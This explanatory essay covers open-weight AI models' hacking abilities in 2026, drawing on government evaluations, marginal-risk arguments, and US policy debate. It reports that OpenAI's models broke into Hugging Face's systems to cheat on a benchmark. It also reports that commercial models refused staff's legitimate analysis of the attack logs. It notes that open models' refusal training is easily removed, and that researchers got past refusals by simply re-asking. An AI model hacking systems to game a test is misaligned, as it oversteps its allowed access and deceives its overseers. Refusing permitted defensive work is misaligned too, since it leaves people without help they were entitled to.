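The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured part of this risk. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

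GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In the network attack, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Open models were cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

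The lag looks longer when tests cover more than hacking. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, the day before the industry letter. They used the simulated network and ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported its scores.

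| Model | Weights published | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in the network attack (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Late July 2026 | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | 54.4% | – |
| Leading American closed models | No | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result on ExploitBench. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it can attack the network of a small, badly defended company by itself if somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and real companies often have both.

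Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that open models are sometimes less adaptable than their scores suggest but are catching up with the models that companies can still control. By September, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months before. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited this result in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

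### How much a release adds

The lag shows how long defenders have to prepare, but not how much risk each release adds, which is called its marginal risk. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, and found that existing studies were insufficient to measure it for most kinds of misuse.

The cyber tests allow a rough estimate of marginal risk. An attacker in July 2026 could already download GLM-5.2, so Kimi K3 added only 8 percentage points on ExploitBench and six steps in the network attack. That increase is modest, but each release becomes the baseline for the next, and the best open score rose from 24 to 54 per cent between June and August. Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single decision, but it works poorly across a series of them because a regulator who compared each model only with its immediate predecessor might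 never find a reason to object.

How much an open model helps an attacker also depends on how well the filters on closed models work. It adds little if the attacker can easily get around the filters on a closed model of equal ability, but a great deal if those filters mostly work.

Actual misuse is similarly hard to interpret. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that an open model can help with a serious crime, but DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

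### Whether safeguards last

Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and improve their filters. AISI's researchers explain that once weights are public, the developer must rely mostly on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. Safeguards did little to hinder the researchers' own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, so they asked again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

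Removing knowledge works better than teaching a model to withhold it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models still resisted learning this material after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can't reason about flaws in code would be bad at programming.

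Z.ai tried another approach with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay in this way before. Z.ai also added systems that screen requests and monitor the model, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training remain when someone downloads the weights. The delay gave vetted security firms a two-week head start, which is useful but far shorter than the time many organisations take to update their software.

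OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are near the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights three weeks earlier.

### Defensive uses

The best evidence for the letter's argument about defence comes from an incident at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems to cheat on a benchmark. Staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused because the material looked like hacking. They then used open models on their own machines. The attacking models were closed, so the episode also supports the letter's claim that closed models can fail badly.

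Open models help find flaws before attackers do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. This is the strongest modern form of Raymond's argument, because a model can read far more code than volunteers will. But the code it reads is ordinary source code, and maintainers still have to write and distribute the fixes.

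In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that open models at most put defenders on equal terms with attackers. He thinks defenders need to get the better model first, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing. He adds that attackers used to be short of talent, because most skilled people don't want to be criminals, and that AI makes up for the shortage. His argument is persuasive for the best models in their first months, but it doesn't apply to a defender like Hugging Face, which needed a model that wouldn't refuse the work. A developer of closed models could solve that problem by verifying security teams and loosening the filters for them, but the developer would then be deciding who counts as a defender.

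### What users value

People who run open models at home give somewhat different reasons from those in the letter. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running and adapting models on one's own computer. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed a sample of well over 100 busy discussions.

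Some members, whom the researchers call purists, apply the standards of open-source software to AI. One group of purists considers a model open source only if its developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights, so that others could rebuild it. Pragmatists welcome anything useful, including weights alone. Members valued reliability, privacy, the chance to experiment, and freedom from what they saw as censorship. The steep learning curve put people off, as did the better performance of closed systems in areas such as handling many languages.

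The wish for privacy is close to what Hughes wanted in 1993, but it hardly appears in the industry letter, which covers organisations' control of their data. Reliability has become a stronger reason to run models locally since the study ended. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable overnight in June 2026, after a letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter could not have switched off a model already on their own machines.

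The members' complaint about censorship is awkward for both sides. Safety researchers regard the removal of a model's refusals as a failure, but it is the main attraction for some users. Most of these users presumably want help with fiction, medicine or ordinary security work rather than crime. If a developer made refusals impossible to remove, the model would refuse some of these legitimate requests as well as criminal ones.

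The study describes an unusually committed group and would miss people who use open models through a company's product, often without knowing it. One researcher did all the coding. Civil liberties groups have made a related case for ordinary people. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, argues that openness can give people more control over AI.

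### Federal policy up to December 2026

The administration did not ban open models that summer. In August, people familiar with its plan for voluntary security checks on advanced AI said the checks would exempt open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The checks would cover the strongest American models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption is strange if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, though open models were less capable at the time and a voluntary scheme would have had little influence over Chinese companies.

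Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes that a ban on dangerous open models would leave them only to criminals. Most people get and run such models through platforms like Hugging Face or cloud companies like Amazon, which the government can regulate. Encryption ran on any personal computer, so May expected it to escape this kind of control. Kimi K3 is too large for that, since its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, more than 17 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. But the obstacle was already much smaller a month later, because GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need only about 160 gigabytes. A ban would also have little effect on computers abroad.

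*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which appeared before Kimi K3, proposed a middle course in which how open each model is depends on a rigorous assessment of its risks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposed a ban on Chinese models, arguing that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compared such bans to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States.

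Congress preferred to promote American alternatives. By early September it was advancing a bill to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had still not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Anthropic had meanwhile acted on its own by stopping customers from altering conversation history, a technique distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning.

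In November the administration considered a milder measure, requiring American companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using the models, without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

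Two days later the House committees published their report, after a seven-month investigation that covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They also argued that China's developers use low prices and state support to make foreign customers dependent, and that new licences already require some large companies to negotiate terms. The point about licences weakens the letter's promise that open weights protect customers from lock-in, because a new licence can make the next version of a model expensive, even though customers keep the version they have downloaded.

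Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The recommendations she lists do not include a ban on ordinary private use. Tracing will be difficult because, as the committees observe, people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Airbnb knows that it uses Qwen, but a small company that buys a chatbot may not know which model it runs on, and a duty to disclose the model would not give the company that information.

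On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that the models lower the cost of AI across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
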